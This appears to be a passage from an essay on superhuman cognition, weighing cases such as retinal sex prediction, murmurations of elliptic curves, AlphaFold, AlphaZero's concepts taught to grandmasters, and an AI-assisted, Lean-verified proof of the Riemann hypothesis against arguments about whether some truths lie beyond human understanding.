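A better reply is that a mind's organisation differs from its equipment. People with face blindness have brains of normal size and speed, but they can't recognise a face the way others do, however long they look. Bostrom's unrealised talents also require no more computing power than a brain has. Of two AI systems running on identical chips, one could have a sense for code that the other lacks. The sceptic may answer that perception, memory and reasoning are still the same basic operations, however a mind arranges them. But chimpanzees also perceive, remember and reason, with neurons much like ours. By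 that standard, the difference between them and us is also only one of equipment, so calling a difference "only equipment" gives no reason to expect the next one to matter less.

Whether there are only a few basic ways of dealing with any problem, and people already have them all, depends on how broadly those ways are defined. It might be true if the categories are as broad as "reorganising information", which covers almost anything a mind does. But a category that includes both counting on one's fingers and proving a theorem is little guide to what a mind can achieve. If the categories are narrower, the sceptic has to show that the list is complete. Being unable to imagine another item is weak evidence, because a mind that lacked a talent would probably find that talent hard to imagine.

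The objection is still a useful warning against inferring quality from results. An observer who saw a machine name the right five coins out of 100 might credit it with a new form of insight, when it had only tried 75 million groups very quickly. The observer would have to count the machine's operations to tell the difference. Checking every group of five takes hundreds of millions of simple steps, while the algebra takes about a million. If ten coins control the light, checking every group takes hundreds of trillions of steps, while the algebra takes no longer than before.

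## Patterns that machines have found and people had missed

AI systems have found patterns in medical photographs, number theory, proteins and chess that specialists had overlooked or could not use. These cases are the best available evidence about superhuman pattern recognition, but a machine can find a pattern first only because it had more examples or did more arithmetic than any person. Holistic cognition is harder to demonstrate, because the machine would have to solve a problem whose answer depends on how its many parts combine, without trying the combinations one by one.

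### The sex of a retina

Doctors have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s, but they knew of no reliable way to tell a man's retina from a woman's. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network trained on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients, with labels such as sex, age and blood pressure, and tested on photographs of 13,025 other patients.

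The network distinguished the sexes with an AUC of 0.97. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, both picked at random, it gives the man's the higher "male" score 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to classifying about 91 per cent of single photographs correctly. In the larger test group, the network's age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time. It predicted serious heart trouble within five years less well, with an AUC of 0.70, about the same as a standard risk calculator that uses blood tests and other measurements.

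Clinicians repeated the result about sex with a commercial tool that requires no programming. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.93 on photographs from the same British collection that supplied the training data. The network also correctly classified 78.6 per cent of 252 photographs taken with a different camera at a London eye hospital, so the signal is not limited to one collection. It was right for 85.4 per cent of eyes with a healthy fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision, but for only 69.4 per cent of eyes with a diseased one. Part of the signal is therefore probably in the fovea. The network was also right for 77 per cent of the photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade.

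People have since learned some of what the networks use. Ipek Oruc's team at the University of British Columbia drew 14 hypotheses from a network's behaviour and eventually confirmed five. Men's retinas tend to have more blood vessels and a darker ring around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* reports that after the team taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts, both groups' accuracy at identifying sex rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to about 66 per cent.

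That is close to what a network achieves with few examples. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on 2,071 photographs of eyes with diabetic disease. The networks were right 66 and 69 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose because the photographs were different. Networks generally do much better with more data.

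| Network | Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Delavari and colleagues, diabetic eyes | 2,071 | 0.75 |
| Oruc's team, healthy eyes | 3,306 | 0.73 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |

Someone who studied one labelled photograph a minute, eight hours a day, would need just over ten years to get through the largest collection. Nobody has tried, so the experiments don't show that people couldn't learn to match the network. A network's accuracy also depends on more than the amount of data. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used 135,667 photographs from a varied group of hospital patients and reached an AUC of only 0.80.

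Most of the signal is still unexplained. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), a formula that adds up features people can measure, such as the shape of the disc, the course of the vessels and the colour of the background, reaches an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Heat maps show which regions influence a network, but not what it detects there. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) describes the specific features as elusive.

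The network may be adding up many weak clues. If each clue alone identified the sex correctly 54 per cent of the time, which a doctor would hardly notice, about 177 independent clues would together give an AUC of 0.97. This would be like the majority rule in the coin example, rather than the odd-number rule, where only the whole combination matters. A second network could test this by scoring small patches of the photograph separately and adding up the scores. If it did as well as the original, the arrangement of the patches would contribute nothing. Until this is tested, the retina case shows that a machine can use a faint, spread-out pattern that experts had missed, but not that it uses the way the parts interact.

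### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x*. Number theorists study these equations partly by choosing a prime number *p* and counting solutions, which are pairs of whole numbers *x* and *y* from 0 to *p* − 1 for which the two sides leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A typical curve has about *p* solutions, and the difference, *p* minus the actual number, is written *a*ₚ. For *p* = 5, the equation above has 7 solutions, so *a*₅ is 5 − 7 = −2.

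Each curve also has a rank and a conductor. The rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions that can generate infinitely many others. The conductor is a whole number built from the primes at which the curve behaves badly, and it measures the curve's complexity.

*Murmurations of elliptic curves* (2022) describes how He, Lee and colleagues collected values of *a*ₚ for thousands of curves and used methods from data science to study how the values differ between ranks. One method was principal component analysis, which researchers also apply to test scores. One analysis used 8,600 random curves of rank 0 or 1 with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000. The discovery itself required only averaging *a*ₚ over all the curves of the same rank, for each prime *p*, and plotting the results. The average rises and falls in waves as *p* increases, and the waves differ between ranks.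 They called the waves murmurations, after the word for swirling flocks of starlings.

This pattern is not visible in a single curve, because the curve's *a*ₚ values vary too much. Near *p* = 1,000, they typically differ from zero by about 32. Averaging 4,300 curves shrinks the random part to about 0.5, so a wave 2 units high would stand out clearly.

The waves stretch out as the conductor grows, so averaging over a wide range of conductors blurs them. Number theorists could have calculated these averages much earlier, but they had no reason to group the curves by rank within a narrow range of conductors.

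People chose the grouping, calculated the averages and recognised the waves, which anyone can see in the plot. The computer handled more numbers than a person could. The case resembles the satellite picture of a hurricane. It is evidence that people can miss patterns in data they already have, but not that machines perceive such patterns in a way people can't.

Mathematicians soon explained part of it. *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2026) recounts that Zubrilina proved that similar averages settle into a definite pattern for modular forms of weight 2, a much larger family that includes the elliptic curves. *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) describes murmurations when the curves are ordered by height, which depends on the size of the numbers in the equation. But it also points out that no theorem, conjecture or even rough argument explained the original experiments,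 which ordered the curves by conductor.

In *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025), Sawin and Sutherland propose an exact formula for the murmurations of curves ordered by height. They call the prospects for a proof for curves ordered by conductor "grim", because mathematicians have almost no statistical results for that ordering. Researchers have also found murmurations in many related families, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the first data set.

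### Protein shapes without a simulation of folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In living cells, the sequence of amino acids and the laws of physics determine that shape, so a natural way to predict it is to simulate the forces between the atoms. However, even if each amino acid could take only three positions, a chain of 100 would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the 2021 paper on DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, simulation required too much computation even for proteins of moderate size, and the available models of the physics were not accurate enough.

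AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had already determined by experiment, and it compares each new protein with related ones from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so positions that change together during evolution are likely to be close together in space.

People discovered this relationship themselves. *Starting at Go* explains that researchers had turned to such statistical methods by around 2010, as it became clear that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy. They still lacked a good way to combine many uncertain hints into one shape. A chain of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs, and the distances within all these pairs have to fit together in three dimensions, so moving one part of the chain may require moving many others.

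AlphaFold solved most of this problem. In a 2020 blind test on proteins whose structures were not yet public, its median error in placing the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold seems to have learned some physics. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) showed that it can rank candidate structures by quality without the evolutionary data. They infer that it has learned an approximate energy function, a way of judging how stable a shape is, and uses the evolutionary data to find the right region among the vast number of possible shapes. Without those data, its predictions become much worse. Judging a shape differs from finding it, just as checking a rule differs from finding it in the example with 100 coins.

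*Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* (2024) reports that OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold, went through similar stages each time its developers trained it, beginning with a one-dimensional representation of the structure. But people still can't learn from AlphaFold how a protein reaches its shape. *Protein structure and folding pathway prediction based on remote homologs recognition* (2023) observes that AlphaFold 2 does not address the physical process of folding.

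AlphaFold supports holistic cognition better than the retina or the murmurations do. The parts of a protein depend on one another, and AlphaFold predicts a consistent overall shape without following the folding step by step, much as AI weather models forecast without solving the equations for the movement of air. This support is limited because AlphaFold needed a huge amount of data and refines its answer over several rounds of calculation. A correct shape also doesn't show that AlphaFold has anything like a person's sense of seeing a whole. But the comparison with simulation shows that recognition can replace an enormous amount of sequential calculation, even when the parts interact.

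### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. It chooses moves by searching through possible continuations and using a neural network to evaluate positions. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be recovered from the network, which means that much of what AlphaZero learned overlaps with what people know.

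Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the part that doesn't overlap. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which amounts to a weighted sum of many internal values. Their method had four steps:

1. For a chosen position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and lines that it had considered but rated lower.
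2. They searched for a direction, using as few internal values as possible, that scored higher throughout the preferred line than in the others.
3. They used positions that illustrate the concept to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and dropped concepts that this student did not learn to apply to new positions.
4. They kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between grandmasters.

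The third step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and the fourth removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100. Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

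| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and worsened on two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the counts for the 13 concepts imply one of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice 0.3, which is moderately good evidence of a real improvement.

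The cause of the improvement is less certain. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters may have started looking for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. When they taught the computer student, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less from those. To make a similar comparison with people, some grandmasters would have to study solutions that illustrate unrelated concepts.

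One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster chose the natural move, putting White's bishop on a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the position of Black's king, because the pawn has moved. AlphaZero can then give up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. White has the better position after this exchange, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

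Adding up the values of the pieces gives the wrong answer here, because a single pawn changes whether the sacrifice works. In that respect, the sacrifice is more like the odd-number rule than a sum of weak clues. But AlphaZero examines many possible sequences of moves before it plays, so it may have found the sacrifice by calculating rather than by recognising a pattern.

Better evidence for recognition comes from a network with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, although it learned from the judgements of an ordinary chess program that does search. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tried to detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in the network's layers. Their accuracy reached 85 per cent in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper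 ones, which matter more for how well the network plays. The deeper layers may organise positions in ways that have no human name, or they may store familiar concepts in a form that the researchers' method can't detect.

### Distinctions with no human concept

The grandmasters learned at least some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) considers the stronger possibility that a language model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. The paper calls these distinctions xeno-representations. The term excludes ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they hear them. It also excludes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, such as a mermaid.

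They support the possibility with a counting argument:

1. A model's internal state at any moment is a list of numbers. A property is any set of such states, for example all the states in which the model is representing Paris.
2. If there are infinitely many possible states, the set of all properties is uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, could include every property. This follows from a theorem of Georg Cantor.
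3. Every description in words, mathematics or computer code is a finite string of symbols, and one can list all finite strings.
4. Some properties therefore have no description.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model running on one has a finite number of states, and one could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. But most of these descriptions would be impractically long. A toy network with ten on-off units has 1,024 states and so 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most one property in about 17 million has a description that short.

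The argument shows that there are far more possible distinctions than people could describe, but it applies equally to a row of ten light switches. Almost all the properties counted this way are arbitrary collections of states that don't affect what the network does. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and they count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and affects the model's computation. They say only experiments can show whether trained models have representations outside human concepts.

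The argument supports its conclusion even less than this suggests, because a trained model cannot use a property that has no description. The model has a finite list of weights, and those weights, together with a rule for reading off one of its representations, are a finite description of that representation. Understanding a distinction is also different from being able to describe it. Most people can recognise a friend's face but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out, while a page of numbers may describe a distinction exactly and mean nothing to anyone.

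Pierucci and colleagues propose searching for xeno-representations without first deciding what they mean. Most current methods start from a human concept, such as deception, and look for something inside the model that corresponds to it, so they will mostly find familiar concepts even if the model also contains many unfamiliar ones. The proposed search would start from any structure that recurs across many inputs. Researchers would strengthen, weaken or remove the structure and compare the effect on the model's behaviour with that of equally large changes in random directions. To avoid being misled by coincidences, they would test the effect on new data with a procedure fixed in advance. They would try to interpret the structure only after these tests. It would count as a xeno-representation if its location and effects were stable but every attempt to interpret it gave a weak or inconsistent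 answer.

They imagine, for example, gradually shifting a model's activity from its representation of love to its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. A halfway point always exists geometrically, so its existence alone is uninteresting. It would become a candidate only if the model used it consistently, perhaps to link personal relationships to self-reference and impossibility through a regularity that nobody can name.

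These tests could show that a structure is real and matters to the model, but showing that no human concept fits it is much harder. The differences between men's and women's retinas would have looked like a good candidate in 2017, and people have since learned to see two of them. Schut and colleagues also found AlphaZero's concepts hard to put into words, yet the grandmasters improved after seeing a few examples. The proposal would therefore benefit from a teaching test, in which volunteers study many inputs that activate the structure and many that don't, then sort new ones. If they succeeded, they would have learned the concept even if they couldn't name it. Failure after long practice would be evidence that the distinction is beyond people, though better teaching might still succeed. Pierucci and colleagues offer a research programme and imagined examples, so whether trained models contain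 xeno-representations remains an open question.

### The objection that machines only fit statistics

The objection that these systems only fit statistics in narrow domains is hard to use against machines alone, because a chess master's chunks also come from experience and hardly help with random positions. The important test is whether a pattern holds outside the examples that revealed it. The retina network was much less accurate on diseased eyes, as one would expect if it relied partly on details of its training data. But AlphaFold was accurate on unpublished structures, and mathematicians proved that something like the murmurations must occur.

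Fitting statistics is also compatible with holistic cognition, because some statistical patterns depend on how parts combine. Protein structure clearly does, and so does the value of the queen sacrifice. These two cases support the idea that a machine can learn to judge interacting parts together, although AlphaZero also relied on search. The murmurations show only the benefit of more data and arithmetic. That benefit could also explain the gap between doctors and the best retina networks, because nobody has given a person a comparable amount of training.

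The objection that these systems are narrow is more serious. Neither the retina network nor AlphaFold can play chess or do the other's task. People also chose the questions when they decided to label retinal photographs by sex, compare elliptic curves by rank and collect protein sequences. AlphaZero created its own examples, but people supplied the rules and defined what counts as winning. A superintelligence would have to find promising questions for itself and recognise patterns across many fields, including ones where data are scarce and answers are harder to check than in chess.

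## Whether some truths would stay beyond human understanding

A superintelligence might discover truths that people couldn't understand even with a patient teacher. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such truths exist. Mathematicians now face a practical version of the problem, because in November 2026 an AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and computers confirmed the proof before anyone could explain it.

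### The universality argument

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine following simple rules can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), calling people universal explainers, meaning they can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. If an explanation requires more memory or speed than a brain has, paper and computers can supply it. Deutsch thinks a truth still out of reach with that help would have no explanation at all, and he compares belief in such truths to belief in the supernatural.

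A related argument is about civilisations instead of individuals. Chimpanzees will never build an aeroplane or a rocket unless they evolve into something else. But it is hard to name anything comparably useful that a superintelligence could do and that human civilisation, without advanced AI, could not do before the end of the universe. On this view, a superintelligence might solve in days problems that would take people centuries, but people could eventually solve them too. Universality would then be like that of a number notation. Once a notation can express every whole number, a better one can only express them more briefly.

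One reply also uses the comparison with numbers, since a notation that can express every whole number may still have no way to express a half. Nobody has shown that people can understand every truth, rather than only every truth of some familiar kind. The lack of examples of truths beyond human understanding is also weak evidence that there are none, since chimpanzees can't name the things that only people can do.

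Another reply is to ask at what IQ universality begins. Someone with an IQ of 70 would probably never understand quantum mechanics, however much time and equipment they had. If universality is all or nothing, there must be a threshold, perhaps at 80, 90 or 130, above which a higher IQ adds only speed. If universality comes in degrees, a machine could have more of it than any person does.

Defenders of universality answer that one broken laptop doesn't show that laptops can't run every program. They add that most people could understand far more than they try to. Someone who spent a whole life on one difficult theorem, with experts always on hand, might well master it. Nobody has tried this with a representative group of people. The laptop comparison works for brain damage, but most people with below-average scores have nothing wrong with their brains, so the question about the threshold remains.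 Defenders could also say that universality belongs to civilisations, which need only a few members who understand each idea, but then they need a reason to think that the ablest members can understand everything.

### Carrying out steps without understanding them

Suppose someone who has never heard of chess gets a printed chess program, reduced to simple arithmetic. By working through the steps for years, this person could produce an excellent move without knowing what a bishop is. The philosopher John Searle described a similar case in 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the man and the rulebook together might understand Chinese, but even they agreed that the man himself doesn't.

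Turing's result therefore shows that people could reproduce anything a machine computes, but not that they would understand it. Deutsch's stronger claim also requires that people can divide any explanation into parts small enough to grasp, then put the parts together and understand the whole. This often works, because someone who has mastered one part can treat it as a single chunk. It might fail if so many parts depend on one another that none of them makes sense alone.

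The phrase "in principle" also leaves out the limits of lifespan and memory. Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that any physical mind has finite memory, computing power and bandwidth, so it has to discard most of the detail in the world and keep what helps it predict. A superintelligence therefore couldn't understand everything either, but its limits could be far wider than ours. If a person can absorb an argument of at most 100,000 pages in a lifetime, and a machine can absorb one a hundred times as long, then only the machine can absorb an argument that can't be made in fewer than a million pages.

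It is hard to know which pages of a long proof are indispensable. For any standard system of axioms, logicians can write a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "this statement has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had a shorter proof, the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the statement is true. The system can also prove the statement by checking every shorter string of symbols, but any such proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The argument above takes only a few sentences because it assumes that the system proves only truths, which the system cannot prove about itself. The length of an explanation therefore depends on the ideas one starts with, and a better mind might find ideas that make some explanations shorter.

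### Cognitive closure

Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* In his terms, a kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property if it has no way of forming a concept of that property. Monkeys can't form the concept of an electron, for example, and McGinn sees no reason to think human beings are the first animals without such gaps. He adds that a property closed to us need not be miraculous, just as electrons aren't.

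His main example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, then argues that people can't grasp this property:

1. Introspection tells people about their experiences, but not about how these depend on the brain.
2. Observation tells people about the brain's cells and signals, but they never perceive consciousness there.
3. To explain what they observe in the brain, scientists need only more physical concepts, so their theories never lead them to the missing property.

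The third step is the weakest. Physicists have formed concepts, such as curved spacetime, that are very unlike anything people perceive, and scientists who study the brain might do the same. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also rejected the comparison with monkeys, because a monkey can't understand questions about electrons and so isn't baffled by them, whereas people do understand questions about consciousness. This is encouraging, but people can understand a question without being able to understand its answer. A schoolchild can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, but very few adults can follow its proof. And if there are truths people can't even ask about, they wouldn't know they were failing to understand something.

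In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel points out that some people permanently lack concepts that others have. People blind from birth don't know what colours look like, and people whose mental age stays at nine can't come to understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If everyone's mental age stayed at nine, general relativity would still be true, and anyone who guessed that some truths were beyond human understanding would be right. We might be in the same position relative to another kind of mind.

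Blindness is the less helpful example, since a blind physicist can understand the theory of light. Nagel's other example, a permanent mental age of nine, shows the gap in the argument from computation. A nine-year-old can follow simple rules with a pencil, so in principle they could carry out every calculation in general relativity. If that were enough for understanding, someone with a permanent mental age of nine could understand every truth. Nagel's analogy shows that the idea of truths beyond us makes sense, though it doesn't prove that there are any.

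### Incomprehensible achievements

It is less clear whether a superintelligence could produce works or inventions too advanced for people to understand. In some fields, a result succeeds only if people understand it. A city that bewildered its residents would be a bad city, however clever the plan. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, but grandmasters have learned some of its ideas from examples.

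Music seems a better candidate. A superintelligence might compose something that sounds to us like static but has a brilliant structure. Hidden structure is easy to produce, though, since an encrypted recording also sounds like static. Other machines could test the music for structure by trying to predict or compress it, which they couldn't do with pure noise. But success would show only that a pattern exists, not that the music is good, which might depend entirely on the listener.

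Some chess endgame moves may be incomprehensible for another reason, which is that they have no underlying explanation. By working backwards from every checkmate, computers have built a database of the best move in every position with up to seven pieces. Some forced wins take more than 500 moves, and experts can't explain many of the moves along the way. Such a move may be best only because of how millions of variations happen to turn out. If so, a superintelligence would find no deeper reason for it than the results in the database.

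An achievement that only a superintelligence could comprehend would have to rest on an idea that made the result unsurprising, helped with new cases, and could not be taught to a person. This is coherent, because general relativity is such an idea for Nagel's nine-year-olds. Nobody has confirmed an example for human adults, although language models may contain representations that match no human concept.

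People might be able to understand most of what a superintelligence invented and still be overwhelmed by it. With enough schooling, someone from sixteenth-century England could learn how a nuclear bomb works, but that ability would not have helped England win a war against a country that had one.

### Finding, checking, following and seeing why

People can mean many different things by understanding a proof, as a simple theorem about odd numbers shows. The first two odd numbers add up to 4, the first three to 9 and the first four to 16. Someone who tries a few cases may notice that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². To prove this rule, we first check that it holds for *n* = 1, since 1 = 1². If it holds for *n*, adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so it also holds for *n* + 1. A computer can check this proof, and a student can follow each step and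 still regard the result as a coincidence.

A pattern of dots shows why adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square number. Adding three dots along two sides of a single dot makes a square of four, and adding five along two sides of that makes a square of nine. Each odd number is the number of dots in the border that turns one square into the next. Someone who sees this can use the same idea to work out that a cube of side *n* needs 3*n*² + 3*n* + 1 more small cubes to become the next larger cube. Being able to use an idea on a new problem is a good test of whether someone understands it.

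### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that nobody can predict the next prime number from the earlier ones, but mathematicians can predict how common primes are on average. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes is never too far from this prediction. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is only about 38,000 too high. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Under the hypothesis, every complex number at which the function equals zero lies on one vertical line, the critical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

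On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge admitted his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke.

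The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after four checks:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent tools.
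4. The proof is valid, according to several checking programs written in different languages. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that separate checks on computers at the University of Waterloo showed the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on and found no errors.

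The first check in the list required human understanding. A computer can confirm that a proof matches a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. People wrote this statement before the proof existed, as part of a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). Unlike the proof, the statement is short enough for experts to examine closely.

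Mathematicians can also use the result without understanding the proof. Yates notes that they had already proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Now that the hypothesis is proved, the conclusions of all those theorems hold.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and it passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years for the first version and less than four weeks for the second. Most of the original length was unnecessary, so the length of a first proof is poor evidence of how complicated a truth is. A shorter proof isn't always clearer, though, and the version Sernau posted to be more readable is about four times as long.

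### What mathematicians understand so far

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument in three parts:

1. Number theory gives an upper limit for a certain weighted sum over primes. The limit holds throughout long ranges of numbers, and such ranges occur arbitrarily far along the number line.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the critical line, the sum would exceed this limit somewhere in those ranges. There are therefore no zeros to the right.
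3. The zeta function has a symmetry that would pair any zero to the left of the line with one to the right, so there are none on the left either.

The second and third parts use familiar methods, but the first is difficult. The proof obtains the limit from long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain has about √*x* links for primes up to *x*, or about a million for primes up to a trillion.

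People have begun to write explanations, but these have a gap at the hardest part. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves an essential arithmetic bound unproved.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Length | Complete proof? |
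|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's Lean code | 20 November | 17 million lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, second version | 22 November | 265 pages | No |
| Sernau's readable Lean code | 25 November | 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Sernau's compact Lean code | 25 November | 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | Short paper | No |

McBurnett writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that no human has read through the original code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Torres collects similar reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Of three AI-assisted results announced that day, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked this one last for how well people had digested it. Scott Aaronson expected distilling its ideas to take years.

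Mathematicians are keen to try to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theory blogger Persiflage (2026) calls understanding the goal of mathematics and looks forward to understanding this proof. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

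So far, the proof gives little support to the idea of cognitive closure. Its main tools, such as theta lifts, are human inventions. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador argues that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves. Zador is not a mathematician, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect to find new ideas in the proof. Still, the main obstacle for human readers seems to be the proof's breadth. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that well, but readers can divide the work.

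It is too early to say how far they will get. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking nearly 2,000 cases. Another team reduced the number to 633 in 1997, which was still too many to check comfortably by hand. People understand the proof's strategy, but it contains no single idea that explains why every case works out. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may end up like this, or someone may find a simple reason for the main inequality. If graduate students can learn the whole argument in ten years, that will be good evidence that a proof can look incomprehensible at first merely because it is new and badly organised. If they can't, that would be weaker evidence of a human limit, because the theorem might have no simpler proof.

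### Trusting a proof that nobody can explain

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should want proofs that people can understand and share. Such proofs have traditionally let a mathematician believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. But De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already trust one another outside their own fields, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, so the contrast with computer-checked proofs is less sharp than it may seem. Several independent computer checks are probably a better reason to believe a theorem than the approval of a few tired referees, but the checks can't supply the insight that would help with other problems.

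A machine could also write an explanation, but people would have to check that it matched the proof. Torres describes an October 2026 warning from Alexander Bastounis and colleagues, who showed that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof that accompanied it. Readers of such a text could think they understood why a theorem was true when the computer had checked a different argument.

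In the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, written before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026) foresaw a major result with a verified proof that nobody could explain. He divides work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, having other mathematicians absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. AI speeds up the first two stages most. Tao expects it to get better at writing too, but warns that a text can be too smooth. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to leave signs of it, such as an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down.

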